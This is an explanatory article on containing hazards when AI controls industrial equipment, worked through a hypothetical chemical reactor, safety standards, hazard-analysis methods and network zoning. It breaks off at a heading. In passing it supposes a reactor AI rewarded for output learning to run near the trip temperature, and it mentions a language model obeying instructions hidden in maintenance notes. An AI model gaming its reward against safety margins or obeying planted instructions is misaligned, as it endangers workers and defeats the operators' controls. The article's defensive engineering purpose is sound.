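# Isolating hazards and controlling operational risk when AI is built into industrial and operational systems

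## Why a hazard is contained before its remaining risk is managed

Factories, hospitals, utilities and large software services now use artificial intelligence (AI) in places where a mistake can injure people or wreck equipment. An AI component may choose how fast a chemical flows into a reactor, steer a robot arm, suggest a drug dose or change the settings of a live server. Most such components are machine learning models, which are trained to fit a large set of examples instead of following rules that someone wrote out. The engineers who build these models into systems draw on functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with the devices and procedures that keep a plant out of dangerous conditions. Its central practice, which is older than AI, is to limit what a failure can do before managing the risk that is left.

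The vocabulary comes mostly from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's basic standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, applies it to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical text. The report is guidance and does not certify systems. A technical specification under the same title is still in preparation, and the comment period on the draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed only in April 2026.

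The concrete-cutting saw used as an example in WorkSafe Victoria's *The hierarchy of control* can illustrate the main terms. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here the spinning blade and the debris it throws out. *Harm* is physical injury, or damage to people's health, property or the environment. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A *safe state* is a condition in which the equipment does no harm, which for the saw means the blade is stopped. A *safety function* brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one specific hazardous event. A brake that stops the blade when the operator lets go of the trigger would be one.

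*Containment* is a looser term that covers measures limiting the harm a failure can do, whatever its cause. WorkSafe Victoria, the state's workplace regulator, suggests a guard on the blade and an isolated work area, which both work the same way whether a fragment comes loose because the disc cracked or because someone cut carelessly. It also suggests a face shield, which deals with some of the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the other measures. TR 5469 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so some residual risk can remain. What counts as tolerable depends on the context and the current state of the art.

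### The order of measures

IEC 61508, as TR 5469 summarises it, puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the people who use the equipment. ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risk, uses the same order.

In a hypothetical chemical reactor, a pump feeds an ingredient into a vessel, and a cooling jacket removes the heat of the reaction. An AI sets the feed rate, which is normally 100 litres an hour. The jacket can handle the heat from up to 120 litres an hour, but the pump can deliver 200. The safest design would replace the pump with one that cannot deliver more than 120, so that no command from the AI could overfeed the reactor beyond its cooling. If the plant needed the larger pump to fill the vessel between batches, engineers would turn to protective devices. A limiter outside the AI's software would refuse any request above 110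 litres an hour. As a backup, an automatic shutdown, called a trip, would close the feed and turn the cooling to full if the vessel got too hot. Engineers would turn to warnings and operator training last.

TR 5469 covers only the middle step. This limits its usefulness, because the biggest decision in the example, whether to let the AI control a 200-litre pump at all, is made in plant design.

Workplace law reaches a similar order by starting from the worker. Under regulation 35 of Safe Work Australia's *Model Work Health and Safety Regulations* (2024), an employer or other duty holder must eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Where that is not reasonably practicable, regulation 36 requires them to do one or more of three things: substitute something less risky for the hazard, isolate the hazard from anyone exposed to it, or install engineering controls. Administrative controls,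 such as procedures and supervision, come next, followed by personal protective equipment, and the regulation introduces each with the words "If a risk then remains". Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Laws* explains that these two come last because they do not control the hazard at its source and they rely on human behaviour.

The official text places isolation ahead of measures for the remaining risk, but it does not rank isolation against substitution or engineering. Safe Work Australia notes that the model regulations are not binding until a jurisdiction adopts them. Amendments described in its *Explanatory Statement* (2025) left regulation 36 unchanged but removed a cross-reference from the rule on protective equipment, so that nobody would read the hierarchy as restricting the use of that equipment.

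"Contain first" is a summary of these rules that leaves out some detail, and no standard has that title. Elimination still ranks above containment, so a plant that can make its product without the hot reaction should do so. The order also reflects preference more than timing, because IEC 61508 treats risk control as a loop of assessment and reduction, and engineers have to assess a hazard before they can decide how to contain it. A high-ranking measure does not remove the need for lower-ranking ones, and Regulation 36 expressly allows a combination of controls where one is not enough.

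### Why learned components make the order matter more

A conventional controller has a specification, a list of statements about what it should do, and testers can trace each of its behaviours to one of them. For a learned model, the training data and the loss function, the formula that scores its mistakes during training, take the place of that list. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, concludes that such a specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Between the training examples, safety depends on the assumption that the model is smooth, meaning that an input between two known cases should get an answer between theirs. Smoothness is hard to ensure for some learning methods.

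Testing can only partly establish that a learned model is safe. In ordinary software, the structure of the program roughly matches that of the problem, so testers can cover a great deal with few tests. According to TR 5469, most learned models lack this correspondence, which makes many established test techniques inefficient or useless. Designers of conventional safety software also usually keep countermeasures separate and verify them one at a time, but adding training data to correct one dangerous behaviour in a learned model may disturb its handling of another. Mathematical proof is the alternative to testing, but the National Academies committee found that the available methods cover narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks.

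A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) often fails without warning, giving a wrong answer with high stated confidence, whereas a worn valve may leak or stick before it gives way. According to TR 5469, such failures occur at the edges of the training data and also after tiny changes to an ordinary input. The academies' report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Adding a second model that recognises unfamiliar inputs would help, but networks tend to learn only the features that their training task requires, so an input that is new in some other respect can pass as familiar.

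Finally, conditions can change after testing ends, which engineers call drift. For example, a technician might replace a sensor with a newer type that has a different bias voltage, so the model receives numbers unlike those it learned from. The right answer can also change while the inputs look the same. In one of TR 5469's examples, a model judges how close a worker may stand to a machine, and somebody increases the machine's speed. In the reactor, deposits might build up inside the cooling jacket, so that a feed rate that was right in January is too high by June, even though the AI has no fault.

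These weaknesses all involve not knowing how often the model will err, on which inputs, and whether anyone will notice. A limiter depends chiefly on knowing how much heat the jacket can remove, which chemical engineers are much better at working out. This seems to be the strongest reason to contain the hazard first. It is consistent with clause 10 of TR 5469, under which an architecture that can tolerate a failure without losing its safety properties is preferable to improving AI quality only. However, the deposits in the jacket also reduce the margin between the limiter's 110 litres and the jacket's 120, so the trip behind the limiter should act on the measured temperature and not on a calculation from the feed.

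### Fewer errors or smaller ones

A plant can have an accurate model without having a contained one, and the reverse. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of Dobbe's cases is the crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, in which a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driving feature hit a tractor-trailer crossing the highway, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. United States investigators found that the control system could not identify a truck crossing the car's path and that Tesla had not designed it to, so greater reliability at the tasks it was designed for would not have saved him. They also found that the design let drivers disengage for long periods, contrary to the manufacturer's own guidance and warnings. Much of the protection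 therefore relied on information for users, the lowest step. Dobbe argues that the vision system needed either to be able to detect such predictable scenes or to be contained by restricting it to situations where its errors could not create a hazard.

Suppose the reactor's AI requests a dangerous feed rate twice a year, and each request, if nothing stops it, ruins €100,000 of equipment. One team retrains the model and halves the number of errors. Another leaves the model alone and fits the 110-litre limiter, so a bad request only spoils a batch worth €5,000. All the figures are invented.

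| Measure | Dangerous requests a year | Average damage per request | Expected damage a year | Worst single event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | €100,000 | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| Error rate halved | 1 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Harm capped, limiter never fails | 2 | €5,000 | €10,000 | €5,000 |
| Harm capped, limiter fails 1 time in 100 | 2 | €5,950 | €11,900 | €100,000 |

In general, if *n* errors a year each cause damage *d*, the yearly cost is *nd*. Halving the errors reduces this to *nd*/2, and capping the damage at *c* reduces it to *nc*, so a perfect cap saves more whenever *c* is less than half of *d*. If the cap fails with probability *p*, the average damage per error is (1 − *p*)*c* + *pd*, which is the formula behind the last row. The worst case is then €100,000 again, but it happens much less often.

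The table's figures are slightly optimistic for both teams. The halved error rate comes from test data, and drift may undo the improvement. If the true error rate is five times the estimate, both totals rise fivefold, to €500,000 a year for the plant with the retrained AI and €59,500 for the plant with the imperfect limiter. The second total is still less than the damage from a single accident without the limiter. The limiter is also far easier to check, since a technician can request 150 litres an hour and watch what happens. However, it does nothing about other kinds of error, such as adding the wrong ingredient, and the 1-in-100 figure assumes that it fails independently of the AI. If both rely on the same faulty flow meter, they can fail together. A plant could also retrain the AI and install the limiter, which on the table's figures would bring the expected damage down to €5,950 a year.

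### The evidence behind the hierarchy

Critics have long pointed out that the ranking of controls began as professional opinion. Ralph Barnett, an early proponent, wrote in 1985 that the hierarchy "was born out of consensus, not research" and that numerous counterexamples disprove its general validity, as quoted in In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”*. Even the Australian model regulations exempt psychosocial risks, those from the design of work or the way people treat each other, from the hierarchy in regulation 36, though duty holders must still manage them under the general rules.

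The most developed version of the complaint comes from medicine. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) used a common American version of the hierarchy to classify 42 risk controls that clinical teams in four British hospitals had planned after a systematic search for hazards. One counted as substitution, six as engineering controls, and the other 35 as administrative controls, which the hierarchy rates as "weak". The three researchers think this result is at least as likely to reflect the hierarchy's poor fit with hospitals as poor design of the controls. The hierarchy puts all training in one category, whether a lecture or an immersive simulation, and ignores how well a control suits its hazard and how much support it has on the ward. If staff don't know a procedure, teaching them may work better than any device.

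Their study shows where hospital controls fall in the ranking, but it did not measure whether the 35 weak ones worked. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) examines effects on injuries across 100 studies covering 120 interventions. It reports results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and 0.5 means that the odds of injury fell by half. For engineering controls, which in this review include elimination and substitution, most of the pooled or single-study estimates lie between 0.27 and 0.44. The estimate for teaching and education was 0.90, with a margin of error that comfortably includes no effect, and the estimate for physical training was 1.04. Engineering controls did best where they worked without any decision by the worker to use them. The leading example is safer devices against needlestick injuries in hospitals,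 which counts against the view that medicine is simply different.

The review has several weaknesses. One estimate for engineering controls, from randomised trials with short follow-up, was 0.72, with a range from 0.29 to 1.83, which is too wide to show whether the controls reduced injuries. Intensive counselling, a behavioural measure, roughly halved the odds of injury at medium term, though on limited evidence. The literature search ended in July 2015, so the review offers little evidence about modern AI. It does support the broad division that places measures at the source, or between the worker and the hazard, above measures that depend on behaviour. It does not establish a fine ranking within the upper group, but regulation 36 does not depend on one.

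A control has to fit the hazard, and this applies to AI too. A cap on the feed rate is a high-ranking control against overfeeding, but it does nothing about a contaminated ingredient. Engineers therefore have to name the hazardous event before they can carry out an instruction to "contain the AI."

### What containment costs

The other objection is that limits remove the benefit that justified buying the AI. TR 5469 acknowledges that simple limits on the output can restrict a learned component so much that it merely reproduces the limiter's behaviour. In the reactor, cold cooling water on a winter night might make 118 litres an hour safe, and the AI could detect this and run at that rate. With a fixed limit of 110, the plant loses 8 litres an hour, about 7 per cent of what it could have produced.

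Part of the answer is that the crudest limit is seldom the only one available. The word "guardrail" suggests a single rail along the edge of a road that stops whatever runs into it. In *New white paper* (2024), which announced its white paper on AI guardrails, the University of York questioned whether this picture is over-simplistic and looked to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways to control risk, above all for general-purpose AI. The reactor example supports that doubt. If its limit is treated as a rail with one position, the argument about performance becomes an argument over where to put the rail. A safety engineer would want to know which event the measure prevents, what it measures, what it does when it acts and in what state it leaves the plant. Those questions lead to a limit that moves with the temperature of the cooling water. This limit gives back most of the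 8 litres but needs another sensor and more analysis.

Containment can also let a plant use an AI that it would otherwise have to refuse. TR 5469 acknowledges that, for some models, no known set of methods can show sufficient risk reduction, so they cannot be used inside a safety function. Its classification of uses still allows them where segregation and control of their behaviour keep them from affecting the safety function. The fair comparison for a contained AI is then often an older controller or a cautious operator, because the plant could not have used the same AI without limits. If the old controller held the feed at 100 litres an hour, a plant that lets its AI raise the feed to at most 110 still gains up to 10 per cent.

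## Finding the hazards and deciding how much authority the AI gets

The hypothetical reactor normally runs at 150 °C. Its trip acts at 180 °C, and heat damages the vessel from 200 °C, so after a trip the cooling has a 20-degree margin to stop the temperature rising. Until now a simple controller has held the feed at 100 litres an hour. The owner wants an AI to adjust the rate continuously to get more product from the same vessel. Before setting limits for the AI, the plant's engineers need to know which of its commands could be dangerous, and when.

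### Working through the reactor with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for answering that question. It treats an accident as a loss of control, whether or not a part breaks. The main manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) describes four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and look for scenarios that could cause them.

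For the reactor, the losses might be injury to a worker, damage to the vessel and a spoiled batch. The next step is to identify the hazards. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than IEC 61508 does, as a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. A vessel at 200 °C is a hazard, and so is a vessel in which unreacted ingredient has built up. A vessel full of hot chemicals is not, because that is normal in this plant.

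The engineers then draw a diagram of who controls what. Managers set production targets. Operators switch the AI on and off and can override it. The AI sends a *setpoint*, the target feed rate, to a flow controller, which adjusts the pump. Readings of flow, vessel temperature and cooling-water temperature go back to the AI and the operators. The trip is separate, with its own thermometer and its own command to close the feed. The diagram shows that the AI gets no reading of how much deposit has built up inside the cooling jacket.

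The third step goes through the AI's one command, changing the feed rate, and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Type | What the AI does | Why it is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Raises the feed to 118 litres an hour when deposits have cut the jacket's capacity to 105 | The reaction makes more heat than the jacket can remove |
| Missing | Leaves the feed alone when the cooling pump slows down | Heat builds up at a feed rate that was safe a minute earlier |
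| Mistimed | Raises the feed before the vessel has warmed up after a start | Ingredient collects without reacting, then reacts all at once |
| Held too long | Keeps a high rate from a cold night into a warm morning | The cooling water can no longer carry away the heat |

The mistimed command is the worst of these because the trip may not protect against it. Closing the feed at 180 °C does not remove the unreacted ingredient already in the vessel.

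Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, break an unsafe control action into five parts: the controller, the command, the type of error, the context and the resulting hazard. The context matters most here, because "the AI raises the feed" only describes the AI's job, and an engineer can't use it to analyze a hazard without knowing the state of the jacket. One of their case studies is similar to the reactor. It covers an insulin controller that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to set doses without a person in the loop. They found that STPA's steps apply to AI but need adapting where a model is opaque or acts on its own.

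The last step is to look for causes. According to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), a controller acts on its *process model*, its internal picture of the equipment, which feedback has to keep up to date. The reactor AI's picture could be wrong because its training records were collected with a clean jacket, or because its thermometer sits in a cool corner of the vessel. Its training may have rewarded litres of product but not penalised running close to 180 °C. Even if the AI chooses correctly, an accident could still happen, for example if the pump sticks or an operator opens a bypass valve just as the AI raises the feed.

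Leveson's main example is a reactor at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands that exploded in 2014 while operators were restarting it after maintenance. Everyone believed the catalyst could not react with the liquid used to warm up the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Hot spots formed where there were no temperature sensors. An automatic protection system then closed off the flare to keep liquid out of it, which also trapped the gas that was raising the pressure. Leveson stresses that the safety features worked as designed. The plant's control system had been set up for normal operation and gave little help during a restart. An AI trained on the plant's records would probably have had the same weakness, because most of those records would have described normal operation.

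Each finding can become a constraint, a condition the design has to guarantee. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes this as inverting the hazard. The reactor AI must have no control of the feed during startup. A high setpoint must lapse unless the AI renews it. If the cooling-water reading stops arriving, the feed rate must drop. Something outside the AI, such as the limiter, must block any feed rate that would produce more heat than the jacket can remove.

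The engineers then have to repeat the analysis on the new design, because the limiter is a controller too. Suppose it also prevents sudden changes in the feed, to protect the pump. If the cooling fails and the AI tries to cut the feed at once, the limiter would slow the cut. The engineers would notice this only by treating the limiter's commands as possible causes of an accident. The remedy is to have the limiter let every reduction through.

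### What HAZOP and FMEA add

Most chemical plants already use an older method from the 1960s, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team takes the plant one section at a time and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to what that section should be doing. On the reactor's feed line, "reverse" prompts the team to consider that pressure in the vessel might push hot contents back up the pipe if the pump stops. Someone studying the AI's commands could easily overlook this hazard. Another common guide word, "other than", leads the team to consider the contaminated ingredient.

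Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through the components or steps of a process. For each one, the team lists the ways it can fail and scores how likely each failure is, how severe its effects would be and how easily someone would detect it. A feed valve that sticks open would rank high, and would prompt the team to check whether the trip closes the same valve. If it does, one fault would defeat both the trip and the AI's attempt to cut the feed.

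Learned components are hard to analyse with either method. FMEA looks for failures, but *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard. HAZOP needs a clear design intention to compare behaviour with. Partly for this reason, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set it aside in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which analysed the use of AI coding agents inside an AI company. The reactor would have a milder form of this problem. Under the old controller, "more flow" meant anything above 100 litres an hour. Once an AI can choose a new rate every minute, the team first has to decide what the intended flow is.

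FMEA can still help if the team applies it to the process that produces the model. TR 5469 includes a version for offline training. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) describes an open-source version for machine learning, which its developers have since extended through use. For the reactor, one entry might be that the training records leave out summer, when the cooling water is warm.

STPA has weaknesses of its own. The number of items to analyse can grow exponentially, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* cites research in which STPA looked useful but took too long for rapid development, and developers often lacked the expertise to use it. Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts working from the same sources to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard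 this as normal for qualitative methods, which make analysts' judgements open to inspection but do not remove them.

### How the methods compare in practice

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of STPA, HAZOP and FMEA on the same AI system. The closest is a study of MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) divided the procedure into eight steps and analysed each with SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP for computer-based systems. SHARD has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. They then used STPA to look for unsafe actions by radiographers and patients, and found seven errors that could occur at any step, such as acting too early or trusting the automation too much. The two analyses led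 the team to refine all 19 of the robot's original requirements and add seven more. One new requirement is that the robot wait for the patient to settle after a change of posture.

This shows that STPA and SHARD can complement each other, but not which one finds more hazards. The team deliberately left technical faults out of the STPA because SHARD had already covered them, so the two methods were not compared on the same hazards. The robot is also still a prototype, and nobody yet knows which hazards both analyses missed.

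Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, give a better idea of how much work STPA takes. Their hospital was introducing a highly automated system that makes a new radiotherapy plan from a scan taken during the treatment session. They identified 119 control actions and 496 ways these could be unsafe, most of which involved interactions between staff and the system rather than system failures. The analysis took a year of monthly meetings, and each team member did several hours of work between meetings. STPA does not rank its findings, so the team added its own screening step and set aside the 257 unsafe actions that existing checks would catch.

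Foote and colleagues describe an earlier FMEA of the same type of system. After a year of treatments, its team revisited the analysis and found several failures it had not anticipated and some original concerns that did not apply. The STPA has not had an equivalent test. The hospital changed its procedures while the STPA was still under way, so Foote's team could not determine how much its measures reduced errors.

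The only direct comparison of methods in this group comes from a fertiliser plant without AI. Leveson describes a 2022 study in which experienced teams applied HAZOP and STPA to the plant's carbon dioxide removal unit. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a flaw in the automatic controls that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team, which knew nothing about the fire, found the flaw with less than half the people and in less than half the time. However, Leveson helped to create STPA, and the study covers only one unit. That unit also had a known incident that its HAZOP had missed, so the comparison could reveal gaps in HAZOP much more easily than gaps in STPA. The result is still relevant to the reactor because most of what HAZOP overlooked was missing or unsafe logic in automatic controllers and operators' wrong assumptions about them.

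Language models could take over some of the work. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that the cheapest model tested could fill in a worksheet for about one US cent, but that only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were semantically valid. The suggested safeguards also relied heavily on procedures, which rank low in the order of measures. Today's models would probably do better than the ones tested, but someone who knows the plant would still have to check their lists for nonsensical hazards and for missing ones, which are harder to spot.

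For the reactor, it seems sensible to use STPA for everything the AI can command and to keep the HAZOP that the pipes and vessels need anyway. FMEA is most useful for the valves and sensors that both the AI and the trip rely on.

### TR 5469's usage levels and technology classes

Once engineers know which commands are dangerous, they can decide how close the AI should be to the safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives an example classification that combines the AI's role with how well engineers can verify it.

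The *technology class* describes how far an AI can be verified. An AI is in class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. It is in class II if those standards do not fully cover it but additional methods can fill the gap, and in class III if no known methods can bring it up to the required standard. One product can contain elements from several classes. For example, the software library that runs a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

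The *usage level* describes the AI's role and ranges from A1, the most critical, to D. The table below shows the logic of the scheme.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but makes no automatic decisions, as in some diagnostics | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
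| B1 | Helps only to develop the safety system, and the resulting function can decide automatically | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
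| D | Stays outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The scheme allows the AI to learn only during development at levels A1 to C, and permits learning during operation only at level D. This restriction makes sense because a model that changes every day soon differs from the one the engineers tested.

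The B levels are easy to overlook. If an engineer uses a language model to write the program for the trip, the AI's role is at level B1, even though no AI runs in the plant.

The entries for class III describe the state of knowledge when the report came out in 2024, so a model could move to class II without changing if researchers found a good enough way to verify it. Class III fares no better at level C than at A1, which seems odd at first because an AI at level C performs no safety function.

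### Four versions of the reactor AI

TR 5469 does not classify reactors, so applying the scheme takes some judgement. The plant could use its AI in at least four ways.

| Version | Usage level | Change that would alter the level |
|---|---|---|
| Display of the expected output of each batch | D | C, if operators start using it to decide how hot to run the vessel |
| Adviser that suggests a feed rate to the operator | C | D, if no suggestion that the operator could accept would affect the trip |
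| Setpoint controller behind an independent trip | C | D, if limits outside the AI keep every command from affecting the trip |
| The trip itself | A1 | C, if a conventional trip does the job and the AI can only shut down earlier |

The operator's approval is not enough to put the adviser at level D, because that level requires segregation and control of the AI's behaviour, and an operator who has accepted 500 good suggestions is quite likely to accept a bad one. The display is at level D only while it has no influence on how people run the plant. An AI display that diagnosed faults in the trip's own thermometer would belong at A2.

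The setpoint controller doesn't touch the trip, which has its own wiring and thermometer, but it can change how often the trip has to act. TR 5469 gives this as its example of level C. Each time a protective device has to act is called a *demand*, and even a good trip occasionally fails on demand. If the AI doubles the number of demands, it also doubles the expected number of failed trips. An AI rewarded for output might well do this, for example by learning to hold the vessel at 175 °C, where an ordinary fluctuation reaches 180 °C. A controller that detects failing cooling sooner than people do would instead reduce the number of demands.

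This is why class III gets no concession at level C. The engineers who designed the trip assumed a certain number of demands a year, and nobody can tell whether that assumption still holds if the AI's behavior can't be predicted.

A plant that wants to use a deep neural network as its setpoint controller may therefore have to get it down to level D, usually by limiting its commands from outside so that even the worst sequence of requests cannot heat the vessel to 180 °C. Safety then depends on the limiter, so engineers have to verify it as carefully as any other part that safety depends on. A strict assessor might object that the AI still affects the trip even when it respects every limit, because if the cooling pump fails, a vessel fed at 110 litres an hour will heat up faster than one fed at 100. The objection seems correct, and the plant would have to show that the trip can cope with a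 cooling failure at 110 litres an hour, whether or not the AI chose that rate. Alternatively, the plant could use a simpler model that engineers can verify at level C.

At level C, the AI is also not allowed to keep learning from each batch, although this would help it adapt to the deposits in the jacket. Engineers can get much of the same benefit by retraining it offline every few months and testing the new version before they install it.

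Using AI as the trip itself is the hardest option to justify. A learned model might recognise a runaway reaction at 165 °C from the shape of the temperature curve, well before a fixed threshold would trigger. But at A1, the plant would have to verify the model to the same standard as any other trip. The easier design keeps the conventional trip at 180 °C and gives the AI a separate command that can only close the feed early. TR 5469 assigns level C to AI of this kind, which clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. If the AI misses a runaway, the plant is no worse off than before. The plant does need to watch for false alarms, which would waste batches and might tempt operators to switch the AI off.

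### The successor to TR 5469

Unlike TR 5469, its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. The project began as a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, which the committee cancelled on 6 May 2024. The same day, it registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which took over the requirements. Part 2 provides guidance, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, and Part 3 gives examples. The split did not change the scope.

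Part 3 does not seem to have progressed since its comment period closed in April 2026, the latest stage ISO/IEC has recorded. None of the three parts appears to have been published, so the reactor's owner cannot yet claim to comply with TS 22440. The older standards will still be needed after publication. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, gives the scope of Part 1, under which users should apply it together with the relevant functional safety standards.

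### Language models and safety decisions

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published non-binding guidance on AI in *operational technology* (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), they judge that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, or make up plausible but false information. Elsewhere they mention that its reasoning is hard to audit and that it may respond too slowly.

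Language models have improved a great deal in the year since, which weakens some of the reasons. The best current models make fewer factual errors. Speed remains a serious problem for a robot arm, but it was never a problem for every plant, because a large vessel may take minutes to heat up and a model can answer in seconds.

Good average performance does not show that a trip is reliable enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a trip fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure. The tests would have to include the rare conditions in which accidents happen, and each new version of the model would need a new set of tests. Engineers can avoid most of this testing with a conventional trip, because it only compares a temperature with 180 °C and its parts have long service records.

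More capable models still have the other difficulties. A language model that reads maintenance notes may follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in them (prompt injection). CISA and its partners also consider it unresolved whether current techniques for explaining a model's decisions would be adequate for OT. Under TR 5469, a language model would probably still be in class III, for which no adequate methods are known at A1. The agencies' judgement therefore still holds for the trip, now mainly because nobody can demonstrate the required reliability, however good the model may be. A language model would also add little to the trip, which only has to compare two numbers.

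The judgement applies less clearly to the other three versions of the reactor AI. The agencies do not define a "safety decision", and choosing between feed rates of 104 and 107 litres an hour is hardly one if an independent trip and a limiter are in place. The agencies expect companies to use language models mostly on business networks, possibly with data exported from the plant. A model that read such data and explained to an operator why yesterday's batch ran hot would fit that description. If it also recommended today's feed rate, it would be an adviser at level C. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors, and the reactor's operators would need to do this before accepting the recommended rate.

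## Separating the AI from safety functions and plant networks

Suppose the reactor's owner wants the AI to set the feed rate, behind a limiter and an independent trip. To count as usage level D, where an AI cannot affect the safety function, the AI has to be actually separate from the trip. Equipment drawn as separate boxes may still share a thermometer, a computer, a network or a technician's laptop. Engineers therefore have to establish where each piece of equipment sits and what can pass between them.

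### The Purdue levels

The Purdue model, the usual way to map an industrial site, sorts computers and devices into levels by their distance from the physical process. CISA and its partner agencies list uses of AI at each level in their December 2025 guidance. The reactor's equipment would fit in roughly as follows.

| Level | Equipment | In the reactor | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
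| 0 | Sensors, pumps and valves | Thermometers, feed pump | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Flow controller, limiter | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operators' screens | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Historian, the database of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
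| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Planning and office computers | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows or analyse plant and business data together |

Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, but a model's level is a poor guide to what it has the authority to change. A language model on the office network that could change the feed rate would be more dangerous than a predictive model at level 1 that only raises alarms. The reactor's AI would probably run at level 2 or 3, where all of the agencies' examples monitor or advise without changing setpoints. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

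### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, divides a plant by security needs. A *zone* is a group of equipment with the same security requirements. ISA (2020), the American edition of part 3-2, defines a *conduit* as a group of communication channels that connects two or more zones and has common security requirements. Engineers divide the plant into zones and conduits, assess the risk to each, set target security levels and write down the resulting requirements. The ISA text has separate requirements for splitting off business computers, safety equipment, temporarily connected devices, wireless devices and anything connected through an outside network.

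The flow controller and the trip are both local controllers, so they belong at level 1, but they go into different zones. The safety zone would hold the trip, its thermometer, its valve and the workstation used to program it. The control zone would hold the flow controller, the limiter, the operators' screens and the historian. An AI server on site would have its own zone, and so would a contractor's laptop while it is plugged in.

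*Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* (2026) argues for more detailed guidance on how to build zones and, in particular, conduits. The reactor needs this detail because a line on the drawing between the AI and the flow controller could represent one number a minute or full remote access. Zones also address only security, so two controllers in different zones can still share a power supply and stop together if it fails.

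### Safety controllers, sensors and valves

The reactor's trip should be separated first, because it has to work when everything else has failed. It needs its own thermometer, controller and feed-line shut-off valve. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises keeping a control system independent and separate if its failure could place more demands on a safety system, as a failure of the reactor's AI could.

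Sharing sensors and valves between control and safety systems saves devices, wiring and piping. Emerson, which sells both kinds of system, acknowledges that many existing plants do this, traditionally by splitting one sensor's signal. IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for the process industries, allows some sharing. According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, the standard discourages it in general and prohibits it where the failure of a single device would both start a hazardous event and stop the safety system from acting. A shared thermometer in the reactor would be such a case. If it stuck at 150 °C, the AI could keep raising the feed while the vessel overheated, and the trip would never receive a reading of 180 °C.

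The trip can still send its temperature reading to the operators' screens. The AI could compare that reading with its own and report any difference. This is safe as long as nothing can travel back to the trip.

Some controllers run the control program and the safety program in one unit. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, notes that the two programs may then share a processor. Software tools help keep them apart, but demonstrating that the programs are independent is harder. Anyone who also put a learned model on this unit would have to show that the model could neither delay nor corrupt the safety program.

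### Computing

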